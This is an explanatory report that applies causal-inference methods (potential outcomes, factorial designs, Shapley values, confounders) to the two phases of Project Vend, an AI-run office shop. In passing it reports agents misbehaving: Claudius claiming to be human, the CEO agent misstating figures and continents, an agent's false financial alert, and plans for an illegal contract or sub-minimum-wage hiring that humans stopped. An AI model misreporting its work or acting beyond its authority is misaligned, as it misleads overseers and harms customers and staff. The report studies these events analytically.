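# Causal inference across successive phases of a single AI-run shop

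## The shop, its two phases and the basic terms of causal comparison

Project Vend is an experiment in which an AI system runs a small shop for the staff of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models. Anthropic started it in 2025 with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems by letting them manage businesses. The shopkeeper is an AI agent, a language model that repeatedly reads messages and records, uses tools such as web search, receives the results and picks its next step. The shop lost money in its first months but was earning steadily by the end of the year. Over that period, its builders replaced the model twice, added tools, rewrote the instructions and put a second agent in charge of the first, while the business grew from one fridge in San Francisco to machines in three cities.

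To repeat that improvement or judge an explanation of it, we need to know which of the changes produced it. In this report, the *set-up* is the full configuration of the shop's agent at one time. It has four *components*: the model (which version of Claude), the tools (what the agent can look up or operate), the instructions (the standing text the model receives, often called the system prompt) and the management structure (how many agents there are and which agents report to which). A *phase* is a period that the people running the shop treat as having one set-up, even if they kept adjusting it.

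### Phase one: a single agent and a fridge

The first shop was a small refrigerator in the office lunchroom, with stackable baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. According to *Project Vend*, Anthropic's account of this phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran the shop for "about a month". Under its instructions, Claudius owned a vending machine and had to earn a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

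Claudius could search the web for products and send emails, though the emails reached only Andon Labs. The firm's staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, unknown to Claudius, also played the part of the wholesalers. Claudius could keep notes, because the shop's full history would have been too long for the model to process at once. It talked to customers over Slack, the office messaging service, and could change the prices at the checkout. One agent did everything, so there was essentially no management structure.

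In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview, Andon Labs founders Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund recall that they reused almost all the code from their simulated vending business and had a first version of the shop in about three days. Petersson also remembers the model as Sonnet 3.5, but Anthropic's account, which is much closer to the events, names 3.7 and is probably right. The discrepancy is a reason for caution about relying on memory for details of the set-up at a given time.

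The shop lost money, largely because Claudius gave in to its customers. It gave discount codes to people who argued for them, announced that it would stop, and resumed within days. When one employee offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it asked customers to pay into an account that did not exist. The steepest fall in the shop's net worth came from tungsten cubes, small and very heavy blocks of metal that an employee had requested as a joke. Other employees then wanted them, and Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. Lewis-Kraus reports in *What Is Claude?* that cube sales cut the shop's net worth by 17 per cent on a single day in April.

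It is unclear exactly when phase one ends. According to Anthropic, Claudius claimed to be a human who would deliver goods in person from 31 March to 1 April 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes the company's later chart of weekly profit as beginning in March, with heavy losses in April and May. A phase of about a month can hardly cover all of those weeks. Andon Labs had also given Claudius better tools by the time Anthropic published its account on 27 June, so cutting the chart at that date counts some weeks with improved tools as phase one.

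### Phase two: what changed, and when

The second account, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), appeared on 18 December and covers changes to all four components. Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the old model. The revised instructions made Claudius check price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request. Earlier, it had immediately quoted a low price and an optimistic date. The new tools included a customer relationship management (CRM) system, a database of customers, suppliers and orders.

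The management structure changed most visibly. Anthropic added a "CEO", an agent named Seymour Cash, which set Claudius targets such as selling 100 items in a week and received its reports in a Slack channel. Discounts fell afterwards and refunds rose. Petersson says in the interview that Claudius kept agreeing to give things away because it was trained to be a helpful assistant, so Andon Labs wanted a second agent with firm instructions to put profit first. Another agent, Clothius, took over T-shirts, hats and other branded goods. Backlund also describes a change that Anthropic does not list. Claudius had been switching between up to ten Slack conversations at once, so Andon Labs split it into parallel branches that each handled one conversation and shared some memory.

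Anthropic's text gives no calendar dates for these changes. One of its charts marks the arrival of the CRM and the new machines, but the order of the other changes mostly has to be inferred. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, a story of 17 November 2025, mentions machines in the New York, London and San Francisco offices, so all three sites were open by then. The CEO agent was probably introduced earlier. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025*, released on 28 August, describes an unnamed customer's office where a CEO agent and two operations agents had worked together "for months". The messages it reprints were written by Sonnet 4. The CEO there was fond of the word "empire", as Seymour Cash was. If this is the Anthropic shop, which is likely but unconfirmed, Cash was in post by early summer.

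A message from Cash that Anthropic reprints supports the same conclusion. It mentions a "Q3 Mission", and the third quarter of a calendar year runs from July to September. This is weak evidence by itself, because an agent can get the quarter wrong and the same message contains an arithmetic error. A target of $15,000 less $2,649.20 leaves $12,350.80, but Cash wrote $12,287.25.

| Component | Change in phase two | Date |
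|---|---|---|
| Model | Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 | Not given; probably by 28 August 2025 (Andon Labs) |
| Model | Sonnet 4.0 to Sonnet 4.5 | Not given |
| Instructions | Check price and delivery time before quoting | Not given |
| Instructions | Firmer prompts against discounts and against the agents' all-night chats | Not given; the prompts on chats came after the CEO |
| Tools | Customer database (CRM) | Not given in the text; labelled on a chart |
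| Tools | Purchase cost always visible in the inventory | Not given |
| Tools | Web browser for checking prices, deliveries and suppliers | Not given |
| Tools | Payment links, so that customers pay before Claudius orders | Not given |
| Tools | Reminders; feedback forms | Not given |
| Management | CEO agent, Seymour Cash | Not given; probably by early summer 2025 (Andon Labs) |
| Management | Merchandise agent, Clothius | Not given |
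| Management | Parallel branches of Claudius (Latent Space) | Not given |
| Outside the set-up | Second machine in San Francisco | Not given in the text; labelled on a chart |
| Outside the set-up | Machines in New York and London | Not given in the text; labelled on a chart; open by 17 November 2025 (CBS News) |
| Outside the set-up | Laser etching machine, which Andon Labs bought for decorating cubes | Not given |

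The changes in the last three rows don't belong to any component. They altered the business around the agent but not the agent itself, though they could still affect profits.

Anthropic cautions that there is "not a completely clean demarcation between phases", because it kept changing the architecture throughout. "Phase two" therefore covers a series of set-ups that used at least two different models. The changes continued after December. In the 2026 interview, Backlund says that the shop had moved to the latest Sonnet model, that Cash now ran new projects while Claudius handled daily requests, and that the agents could complete Amazon purchases themselves. In the December account, Claudius still could not pay, so a human had to approve each order.

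### What the profit chart shows

The main evidence that phase two went better is a bar chart of weekly profit. The Decoder describes deep losses in April and May 2025 and unbroken weekly gains from October onwards. Anthropic says, a little more cautiously, that weeks with a negative margin "were largely eliminated" as the phase progressed. This timing fits Andon Labs' August report that none of its agents, at any customer, had yet made a meaningful profit, although its staff regularly stepped in to help.

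Anthropic pooled all the shop's locations in the chart, so total profit can rise and losing weeks (the red bars) can become rarer simply because there are more machines. Suppose, with invented figures, that one machine earns $50 in an average week, with a standard deviation (the usual size of the swings around the average) of $100. If the swings follow a bell curve, that machine loses money in about 31 weeks out of 100. With three more identical machines, whose good and bad weeks are independent of one another, average profit is four times as large, at $200. The standard deviation only doubles, also to $200, because the swings partly cancel. The four machines together therefore lose money in about 16 weeks out of 100, roughly half as often as the single machine, even though none of them is better run.

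Pooling alone cannot explain the improvement. Four machines that lose money on average lose it more consistently than one, and extra sites run as badly as the lunchroom fridge was in April would have deepened the losses. Something besides the number of machines must have improved, at least at some sites. But Anthropic has not published weekly profit by location, so the chart does not show whether the original San Francisco shop recovered, or by how much.

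### One shop, one outcome

Even with a separate record for every machine, a harder problem would remain. To claim that a change caused a result is to compare what happened with something that did not happen, the *counterfactual*, which is what the shop would have done in the same weeks without the change. On one undated day Cash congratulated Claudius on revenue of $408.75, which was 208 per cent of the day's target. The target was only a goal, so it is not the counterfactual. To judge the CEO, we would need to know the revenue that Claudius would have taken on that day, from those customers, with no CEO above it.

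Let Y(new) stand for the profit of a given week under the new set-up and Y(old) for the profit of that same week under the old one. The effect of the change in that week is Y(new) − Y(old). The shop goes through each week once, under one set-up, so even perfect accounts would contain only one of the two numbers. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Every method for estimating an effect uses a substitute for the missing number, and the methods differ in how believable the substitute is.

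The most familiar stand-in is a *control condition*, a second shop or part of the same one that runs during the same weeks without the change and is otherwise as similar as possible. Project Vend's published reports include no such comparison. Phase one is an imperfect substitute because it took place in other weeks, with customers who had only just met Claudius. The second San Francisco machine could have served as a control if Anthropic had kept it on the old set-up, but nothing suggests that it did. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, using six different models between them. The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations* mentions one at xAI, a rival developer. Those shops are poor controls for Anthropic's because they had different customers and models. Anthropic did let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try the set-ups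 of both phases, though as a stress test in a newsroom.

A missing control condition also weakens broader claims. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Petersson looks back on a year of the business and doubts that humans could do much better. He may be right, but he doesn't compare the AI with a human shopkeeper who had the same fridges, customers and unpaid requests for unusual foods.

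*Replication* means running the same set-up again from the same starting state, to learn how much the result varies when nothing has changed. Each phase of Project Vend ran only once, and the worst loss of phase one, on tungsten cubes, grew out of one employee's joke. If the same Claudius had started again with the same fridge and balance, perhaps nobody would have asked for tungsten and phase one would have looked merely mediocre, or somebody might have asked for something worse. The separate weeks of a phase can't replace separate runs, because each week inherits the stock, notes and reputation of the week before. Repetition is routine in simulation. For example, Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulated shop whose score is an average over five runs per model.

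A *confounder* is something else that changed at the same time and could explain the difference in results. Anthropic reports one: by phase two, its employees "had begun to tire" of pressing Claudius for deals. Fewer requests would lead to fewer discounts, whatever the model, prompt or CEO. Another is the laser etching machine. Tungsten cubes were the main loss-maker in phase one, and Anthropic says it became much easier to make some of them profitable once Andon Labs could engrave logos in-house. Help from Andon Labs staff may be a third. Andon Labs found that a human reminder about profitability could get an agent back on track, but there is no published count of these reminders for either phase.

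What counts as a confounder depends on the question. The customer database is a confounder if the question is whether Sonnet 4.5 made the shop profitable, because the database was also introduced between the losses and the gains. It is not a confounder if the question is whether Anthropic's changes as a whole made the shop profitable, because it is one of those changes. The customers' tiredness is a confounder for both questions.

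## Stating which effect is in question and how it will be measured

If the question decides which events count as confounders, it has to come first, and "what made the shop profitable?" is too vague to guide an analysis. A company that plans to copy all of phase two needs to know what the changes did together. The owner of a similar lunchroom fridge, with money for one improvement, would rather know what a newer AI model does when everything else stays the same. Someone paying for a second agent to supervise the first might ask what they would lose by switching the supervisor off. One of these effects can be large and positive while another is negative.

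### Package effects, component effects and interactions

Let Y(m, t, i, s) be the shop's average weekly profit with a given model (m), tools (t), instructions (i) and management structure (s), where each is 0 for the old version and 1 for the new one. Y(0,0,0,0) is the profit of the phase-one set-up, Y(1,1,1,1) is the profit of the finished phase-two set-up, and Y(1,0,0,0) is the profit of the phase-one set-up with only the model replaced. Each Y is a *potential outcome*, the profit the shop would have made under that set-up, whether or not anyone tried it. To keep the comparison fair, we suppose that every set-up starts with the same stock, balance and customers and runs for the same number of weeks.

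The package effect is the difference between making all the changes and making none:

Y(1,1,1,1) − Y(0,0,0,0)

A component effect means nothing until we state what the other components are doing. For the model, with the others held old, it is

Y(1,0,0,0) − Y(0,0,0,0)

and with the others held new it is

Y(1,1,1,1) − Y(0,1,1,1)

The fridge owner needs the effect with the other components held at their old settings. Anthropic's doubts about its CEO concern the effect with the other components at their new settings. Its suggestion that the business may have started to make money in spite of Seymour Cash implies that Y(1,1,1,1) − Y(1,1,1,0) was below zero. That could be true even if the whole package had a large effect, and even if the CEO would have helped Claudius in phase one, when it was running the shop badly.

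An interaction is the gap between two such versions of a component effect. For the model and the tools, with instructions and management held old, it is

[Y(1,1,0,0) − Y(0,1,0,0)] − [Y(1,0,0,0) − Y(0,0,0,0)]

The shop's design makes at least one interaction likely. According to Anthropic, Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model. A model upgrade that would replace only the shopkeeper in a one-agent shop therefore replaces both the shopkeeper and the supervisor in the phase-two shop.

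Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin (2012), in *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model*, work out this notation for experiments on several factors with two levels each. They require that a treatment have no hidden versions, so a 1 has to mean the same thing every time. Project Vend doesn't meet this condition, because a 1 for the model means Sonnet 4.0 in some weeks of phase two and Sonnet 4.5 in others, and a 1 for the tools could mean the customer database alone or the full set of tools. The simplest remedy is to define "new" as the set-up in use on a particular date, for example 18 December 2025, when Anthropic published its second account, and to give the intermediate set-ups between the two phases their own labels.

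### How many set-ups there are

Four components, each old or new, make 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible set-ups, each with an unknown profit. These 16 profits can also be expressed as a baseline and 15 effects: one for each component, six interactions between pairs, four among three components and one among all four. Two phases give us two of the 16 profits, and so one difference. That difference estimates the package effect if nothing outside the set-up changed, but it is consistent with any division of the credit among the components.

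Adding the four changes one at a time is better than adding them all at once, but less so than it seems. The experimenter sees only five of the 16 possible set-ups, including the old shop and the new one. Each change's effect is measured once, with the earlier changes in place and the later ones missing, so any interaction between changes is counted in the effect of whichever comes later. The changes could also be made in 24 different orders, and a shop follows only one of them.

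The figure of 16 understates the number of possible set-ups, because the four components are themselves bundles of changes. The published accounts of the shop list at least 11 separate changes to tools, instructions and management, besides the three models. Treating each change as present or absent gives 3 × 2¹¹ = 6,144 set-ups, though some make no sense, such as one with a prompt against all-night chats with the CEO but no CEO.

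### Why the order of changes moves the credit

Take an invented shop that changes only its model and its tools, with these average weekly profits:

| | Old tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | −$100 | −$60 |
| **New model** | −$40 | +$100 |

Suppose the builders install the new model first and profit rises from −$100 to −$40, so the model is credited with $60. The tools then raise profit to +$100 and are credited with $140. If the builders had added the tools first, the tools would have been credited with $40 and the model with $160. Both calculations are correct, and profit starts and ends at the same values, but a team that used the first order would recommend buying better tools, while a team that used the second would recommend upgrading the model.

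The interaction is $160 − $60 = $100, or equally $140 − $40 = $100. If the effects of the two changes added up, the full shop would break even, since −$100 + $60 + $40 = 0. It earns $100 instead, and this extra $100 exists only when both changes are present. This could happen in a real shop if the old model ignored the purchase costs that a new tool displayed, while the new model couldn't see those costs without the tool.

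One option is to average over the orders. The model then gets ($60 + $160) / 2 = $110 and the tools get ($140 + $40) / 2 = $90, which add up to the package effect of $200. This average is the *Shapley value*, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint gain. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) applies it to an agent with four modules, for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, after running all 16 combinations. The rule divides the gain fairly between the components, but it doesn't predict the result of any decision. Removing the new tools from the finished shop would cost $140 a week and adding them to the old shop would gain $40, so neither change would have an effect of $90.

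Studies also define "interaction" differently. Dasgupta and colleagues follow the usual convention for factorial experiments, which divides the interaction between two factors by two, and would report $50 for this shop. Their main effect for the model is $110, which equals the Shapley value when there are only two factors. It helps to check which convention each study uses before comparing their interactions.

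### Whether interactions are large in practice

In the invented shop, the interaction is half as large as the package effect. If interactions in real shops were always close to zero, the order of changes would hardly matter, and we could measure each component's effect from a single step.

The effect of a change to an AI agent may depend on which model the agent uses. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components on questions that require facts from several documents. With a small model of 8 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), adding a self-evaluation prompt to an agent with tools lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.212. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the same prompt raised the score from 0.369 to 0.441. The effect was therefore −0.072 with the small model and +0.072 with the large one, an interaction of 0.144. These figures come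 from single runs. Over ten runs, the small model's loss shrank to 0.040, and Liu did not repeat the test with the large model, so the size of the interaction is uncertain. Liu also notes that the two models differ in more than size.

Liu also reports a contrary result. For the small model, a formula that just adds up five separate effects explains 91.6 per cent of the variance among the 32 combinations, and adding terms for pairs worsened its predictions for left-out combinations. Liu concludes that a component's value can be judged largely by itself. This offers a shop limited reassurance, because access to tools dominated the scores, which averaged 0.204 with tools and 0.043 without, and any formula with a term for tools would fit such data well. The fit was also made within one model, so it does not show whether a component does the same job after a model upgrade.

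Comparisons of models across *harnesses* address that point more directly. A harness is the software around the model that determines what it sees, how its actions take effect and when it stops, so it includes the tools, most of the instructions and some of the management structure. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects leaderboard results for software repair in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 per cent in one harness and 34 per cent in another, while GPT-5 scored 46 and 12 per cent. Both models lost 34 points, so Sonnet leads by 22 points in either harness and the interaction for this pair is zero. But o4-mini lost nearly 48 points from the same switch.

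Newer studies find that a harness's effect depends more on the model. *SciWorkBench* (2026) compares four models on scientific work in two harnesses, and neither harness was better for every model. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) covers 66 pairings of model and harness. It describes how a model that often makes a certain kind of error gains more from a harness that catches that error, which seems relevant to Claudius.

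The same mechanism may be at work in Project Vend. In the Latent Space interview, Backlund says that with the latest Sonnet model Claudius is better at not quoting prices that are too low, so a strict CEO is needed less. If he is right, the interaction between model and CEO is negative, unlike the one in the invented shop, because the upgrade removed some of the errors that the CEO was there to catch. This is a founder's impression, and the shop changed in other ways too. Still, it is a good reason for anyone who credits the model or the CEO with an effect to say which version of the other they are assuming.

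### What counts as profit

So far Y has stood for "profit", but Anthropic used a different measure in each of its two accounts. The phase one chart shows the shop's net value over time, which is what the shop is worth at a given moment. The phase two chart shows profit over time, which is what the shop gains or loses in a period. A week's profit equals the change in net value over that week, so we can convert one into the other, but only if both count the same things and nobody puts money in or takes it out. Anthropic has not published the rules behind either chart.

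The way we count unsold stock can by itself change which set-up looks better. Suppose Claudius buys ten tungsten cubes at $80 each in the last week of an old set-up and sells them at $50 each in the first week of a new one. If we count only cash, the old set-up lost $800 and the new one made $500, so the new one looks better by $1,300. If we value stock at its purchase price until it is sold, the old set-up broke even and the new one lost $300, so the new one looks worse. Anthropic blames the steepest fall in the real shop's phase-one chart on the purchase of its cubes. This suggests that the chart either left stock out or valued the cubes at less than Claudius had paid, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it treated stock.

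The reported figures may also leave out the cost of human labour. Anthropic has not published Andon Labs' hourly fee or the hours worked, or said whether the figures deduct the fee. Under the phase-one instructions, Claudius could also ask the firm's staff questions for free. In phase two the agents still needed "a great deal of human support", some of it to get them out of trouble with customers. If that help was free, needing more of it would not lower a set-up's reported results.

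Neither account gives the cost of running the models. Backlund recalls waking up to find that Cash and Claudius had been "burning tokens" all night (AI companies charge for their models by the token, a piece of text). Adding a second agent as CEO raises that cost, so a measure of profit that leaves it out makes the CEO's effect look better than it was.

Counting rent determines whether an AI-run shop is profitable, but it doesn't change the estimated effect of a new model, because the rent is the same under both set-ups and cancels out of the difference. Anthropic gave the fridge its space, whereas Andon Labs' later San Francisco shop, run by an agent called Luna, has to pay rent. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the shop has a lease of $7,500 a month and two human employees. By August 2025, all seven of Andon Labs' vending machines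 together had taken a little over $14,000 in sales, which would cover less than two months of that rent. The costs that matter for the effect of a new model are labour, model use and credits, since the changes themselves can alter them.

Store credit can distort the result most. At one of Andon Labs' machines in 2025, an agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and then let him pay for it out of the same credit. Andon Labs puts the direct loss at $49,000. The loss would not appear in a cash record until the customer started to spend the credit. But $49,000 is probably too high, because the agent later cancelled orders from that promotion.

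The CEO's record in Project Vend raises the same problem on a smaller scale. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of items given away halved, but Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. An analyst who had chosen discounts as the outcome would call Cash a success. Anthropic points out that refunds and store credits give up all the revenue, while a discount gives up only part, so we can't work out the net result without the dollar amounts.

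A workable measure for each location and week would be:

profit = sales − purchase cost of the goods sold − refunds − credits issued − human labour − model use

Here a credit counts as a cost when the agent issues it, less whatever the customer paid for it, and as payment when the customer spends it. Labour should include the hours spent rescuing agents, at a stated rate. It is best to fix the formula before looking at the results, because an analyst could otherwise pick whichever reasonable version favours a preferred change. Publishing each line separately would let readers who disagree about labour, for example, redo the sum.

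The figures must come from payment records, invoices and time sheets, not from the agents. In its message about the quarterly target, Cash correctly stated progress of 17.7 per cent but understated the remaining gap by $63.55. It may have mixed figures from two different times or subtracted wrongly, and we can't tell which from the message. After a night of chatting with Claudius, Cash also reported "$527+infinite pipeline across 4 continents", although the business never had machines on more than two continents. In a worse error, the agent that gave away the $50,000 of credit later sent Andon Labs a financial alert that listed the customer's $1,000 as a major injection of cash, though he had paid with the shop's own credit.

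### What a change log must record

An outcome measure shows when profit rose or fell. To attribute that to a component, we also need a log of changes to the shop written at the time, since even Petersson and Anthropic disagree about which model ran the first shop. Each entry needs the date, the component changed, the reason and the name of whoever decided.

Each entry should give the day and hour when the change took effect and the locations it applied to. If the builders undo a change, that is a new entry. Events outside the set-up, such as a new machine or a reminder from staff, belong in the same log, marked as outside events.

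The entry for the component should give the full text before and after the change, or the exact model version, so that someone else could rebuild both set-ups. A description such as "better prompts" is not enough. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which separates the effects of models and harnesses on medical tasks, is a useful guide to details people forget. When it swaps harnesses, it holds fixed the model version, the software that serves the model, the amount of text the model can process at once and the time limit. It counts retry rules, stopping rules and limits on output length as parts of the harness. A shop's builder could adjust any of these without thinking of it as a change. It also helps to record whether the agent uses what it is given. According to Backlund, Luna had dedicated scheduling tools but lost track of them and planned the staff's shifts in its own text files, so a log listing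 only the available tools would have misdescribed how that shop worked.

The reason for a change matters because builders tend to step in when things go badly. They added the CEO, for example, partly in response to Claudius's discounts. If a change follows an unusually bad week, some of the recovery might have happened anyway, and an analyst can allow for that only if the builders logged what prompted the change.

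Customers and agents, as well as the builders, altered these shops. Customers persuaded Claudius to end every message with a particular emoji, and an agent running one of Andon Labs' machines set up its own board of directors with a trusted customer as chairman. During the vote on a name for the new CEO, Claudius announced that a staff member had been elected CEO. Anthropic writes that the project's overseers had to take control back from him, while Petersson remembers that he resigned the next day. If someone had logged these events at the time, we would know how long Claudius reported to a human CEO, and whether that day's sales belong to the old management structure, the new one or neither.

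## What a before-and-after comparison can and cannot establish

Neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs has published a log of this kind, so readers have to work with two accounts of the shop, one from a time of losses and one from a time that ended in profit. Methodologists call such a comparison a *one-group pretest-posttest design*: an investigator measures a group, does something to it and measures it again. Campbell and Stanley, in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), a handbook for researchers in education, write it as

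O₁ X O₂

Each O is an observation and X is the treatment. For Project Vend, O₁ is the result of phase one, X is everything the builders changed, and O₂ is the result of phase two.

Campbell and Stanley introduce the before-and-after design as a "bad example", although they think it is worth using where nothing better is possible. The difference between the two observations mixes the effect of the treatment with the effects of everything else that happened in between. They sort these other effects into five kinds.

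| Weakness | Meaning | Candidate in Project Vend |
|---|---|---|
| History | Outside events between the two observations | New machines, the laser etcher, help from staff |
| Maturation | People change as time passes, for example by growing bored | Customers tire of haggling |
| Testing | Measuring people changes how they behave | Daily monitoring makes the agent reflect on its goals |
| Instrumentation | The measuring instrument changes | Net value in one chart, profit in the other |
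| Statistical regression | A group chosen for an extreme score tends to score nearer the average next time | Changes that followed the worst losses |

The standard way to rule out other possible causes of a before-and-after difference is to add a control condition. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) lists the one-group comparison among the designs that lack one. Without a control group, we have to ask of each other possible cause whether it occurred, which way it would push the result and whether its effect could be large enough to matter.

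### Events that coincided with the changes

Campbell and Stanley illustrate history, the effect of outside events between observations, with a 1940 study in which students read Nazi propaganda. France fell while they were reading, and the fall seemed more likely than the propaganda to have changed their attitudes. Such events become a more plausible explanation as the gap between observations grows, and in Project Vend the gap was several months.

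The business grew a great deal in that time. Backlund says in the Latent Space interview that, besides the new machines, the San Francisco shop gained "a bunch of shelves" and more space. More shelves let a shop sell more at the same margin, whoever runs it. The design also assumes that the investigator measures the same group twice, but O₁ comes from one fridge and O₂ from machines in three cities, so part of the difference reflects which machines the chart includes. Comparing only the original fridge across the two periods would remove this problem.

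The shop's products changed too. Anthropic writes that many of the items from Clothius, the merchandise agent, made a decent profit, and that the most popular custom product was a stress ball with the company's logo. Employees can look up the price of a soft drink elsewhere but not the price of that stress ball, so margins on merchandise may be easier to keep high. Part of the profit came from goods that Claudius no longer handled, which weakens the claim that Claudius became a better shopkeeper. It doesn't weaken the claim that the package of changes worked, because Clothius was part of the package.

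The shop's move towards special orders began in phase one. Anthropic reports that an employee suggested taking pre-orders for specialised items, and Claudius announced a "Custom Concierge" service to do that. Pre-orders reduce the risk of buying stock that nobody wants. If customers had been moving towards them since the spring, some improvement would have come without a new model or a CEO.

The laser etcher matters because the cubes had lost the shop so much money. Anthropic credits Clothius with finding a way to profit from some types of cube and adds that this became "markedly easier" after Andon Labs bought the machine. This suggests the agent had made some progress before the etcher arrived, but Anthropic gives no margins for the two periods. Comparing engraved cubes with plain ones would be a simple check, since the etcher could only help the engraved ones. If Andon Labs paid for the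 machine and never charged the shop, any higher margin on engraved cubes was partly a subsidy.

### Customers who grew tired

Maturation in Project Vend mostly concerns the customers, who grew tired of haggling. Anthropic adds that people tried to trick the agents less often once an AI-run shop had become normal.

The timing makes this tiredness a serious rival explanation. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), people at every deployment were still trying to fool the agents several times on most days in late August. If interest at Anthropic faded in the following weeks, it did so just before the unbroken run of profitable weeks that began in October.

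There are two reasons to doubt that tiredness explains everything. First, Anthropic says employees had largely moved on to other tricks, including trying to buy gold bars below the market price, and one such purchase would cost the shop more than many discounts on snacks. Second, the machines in New York and London had newer customers, who had had less time to get bored, though some had probably followed the San Francisco shop on Slack. Weekly profit by city would help test the explanation. If the new sites were profitable from their first weeks, tiredness would be a poor explanation.

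Anthropic recognised the problem and took both set-ups to the *Wall Street Journal*, whose reporters were new to Claudius. Anthropic mentions the "creative ways they found to get free stuff" but does not compare how much each set-up gave away. The reporters' success shows that pressure from new people could still work, but not whether it worked less well on the newer agents.

It seems less likely that the agent improved by learning from its months in the shop. Anthropic found that Claudius "did not reliably learn" from its mistakes in phase one. For example, it went back to offering discount codes within days of saying it would stop.

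Testing is a subtler possibility. Campbell and Stanley observe that the first weigh-in of a study on weight control might start people losing weight before any therapy. Andon Labs has something similar in its safety monitoring, a scheduled message that prompts each agent to reflect daily on its goals and actions. The message is meant to expose misbehaviour, but it may also remind an agent that it is supposed to make money. Andon Labs doesn't say when it introduced the message. In June, Anthropic had recommended "structured reflection on its business success" as a remedy for Claudius's generosity, but its list of phase-two changes doesn't include a daily reflection. If Andon Labs added the message between the phases, the instructions changed in a way the list omits.

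### Help from staff

Andon Labs' employees and well-meaning customers both reminded agents of their profit goal. People also stopped individual mistakes, some of which would have cost far more than anything in the phase-one chart.

| Agent's plan | What stopped it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Contract to sell 400 lb of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, which US law forbids | A staff member pointed out the law | Anthropic |
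| Hiring an employee as security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage | A staff member objected | Anthropic |
| Reselling MacBooks for $5 each to people posing as an Andon Labs employee | A human had to approve the purchase | Andon Labs |
| Emailing MIT to license language-processing algorithms for a customer who pretended to have $1 million | The email failed human review | Andon Labs |
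| "Happy Hour" with everything at $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck | Someone questioned the finances, and the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance | Andon Labs |

In the last case, the agent estimated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,345, against $40 of revenue. The agent's estimate may be wrong, but even a tenth of that amount would have ended the business. The profits of these shops therefore result from the combined work of an agent and the people who checked its orders.

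But help from staff can explain an improvement only if the amount of help changed, and human approval of purchases did not change. A person saw every order in phase one, when Andon Labs' staff played the wholesalers, and a person had to approve every order in phase two. This safeguard therefore explains little of any difference between the phases.

The number of reminders is harder to judge because no count has been published. The limited indirect evidence suggests that attention per machine fell. In August 2025, Andon Labs could still read almost every customer conversation by hand. By the 2026 interview, Backlund said the team skimmed the logs and occasionally had models read them, and he thought they were probably missing some things. If reminders also fell, the later phase had less staff help, and a before-and-after comparison would understate the improvement. But a team can read fewer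 messages and still send more reminders, so the direction of this bias is only a guess.

### Recovery that was likely anyway

Statistical regression is the least intuitive weakness on Campbell and Stanley's list. They explain it with an invented test that has an average score of 10 and a correlation of 0.5 between the first and second sittings. Pupils who scored 7 the first time average 8.5 the second time, halfway back to 10, even though nobody has learned anything. This happens because very low scores are partly due to bad luck, and those pupils usually have better luck the second time.

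After its worst week, a shop will probably do better the next week even if nobody changes anything. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shop loses $20 in an average week, and that its weekly results are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $100. The worst of eight weeks will then be a loss of about $162 on average. If the builders make a change after that week and compare that week with an average later one, they will see an improvement of about $142 even if the change does nothing.

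Phase one's steepest loss, on the tungsten cubes, fits this pattern. Unless customers started a similar craze, the following months would have looked better even with the old set-up. Medical researchers can measure this kind of unaided recovery in untreated patients. The textbook chapter *Quasi-Experimental Research* cites a 2001 review by Michael Posternak and Ivan Miller, in which depressed patients on waiting lists improved by 10 to 15 per cent on average before any treatment. Project Vend had no comparison shop that kept the old set-up, so there is no similar measure of how much results would have improved without the changes.

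Regression to the mean, though, can only bring a shop back towards its own average. Anthropic's account suggests that Claudius was losing money in phase one through discounts and free items even in weeks without cubes. If so, an unaided recovery would have meant smaller losses, not months of steady profit. But the old set-up's true average is uncertain because that set-up ran only once.

The risk of regression also depends on why the builders made each change. Campbell and Stanley note that we have less reason to expect regression when a group was selected for reasons unrelated to its extreme score. The remedies Anthropic listed in June (stronger prompts, better search and a customer database) addressed failures it had just described, and the CEO was a response to Claudius's generosity. Anthropic upgraded the model for a different reason, to find out whether newer models had become better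 at running a shop. Regression is therefore more of a worry for claims about the prompts, the tools and the CEO than for claims about the model.

### What the August report adds

Claudius had better tools by late June, and some of Andon Labs' shops were using Sonnet 4 or a CEO agent by 28 August, when the firm wrote that none of its agents had made "a meaningful profit". If a better model and a CEO had been enough to make a shop clearly profitable within a few weeks, at least one of these shops should have been by then. This suggests that they were not enough and that the autumn profits needed something that came later. Candidates include firmer prompts, the rule about checking prices before quoting, Sonnet 4.5, the etcher, the extra sites and the customers' fading interest.

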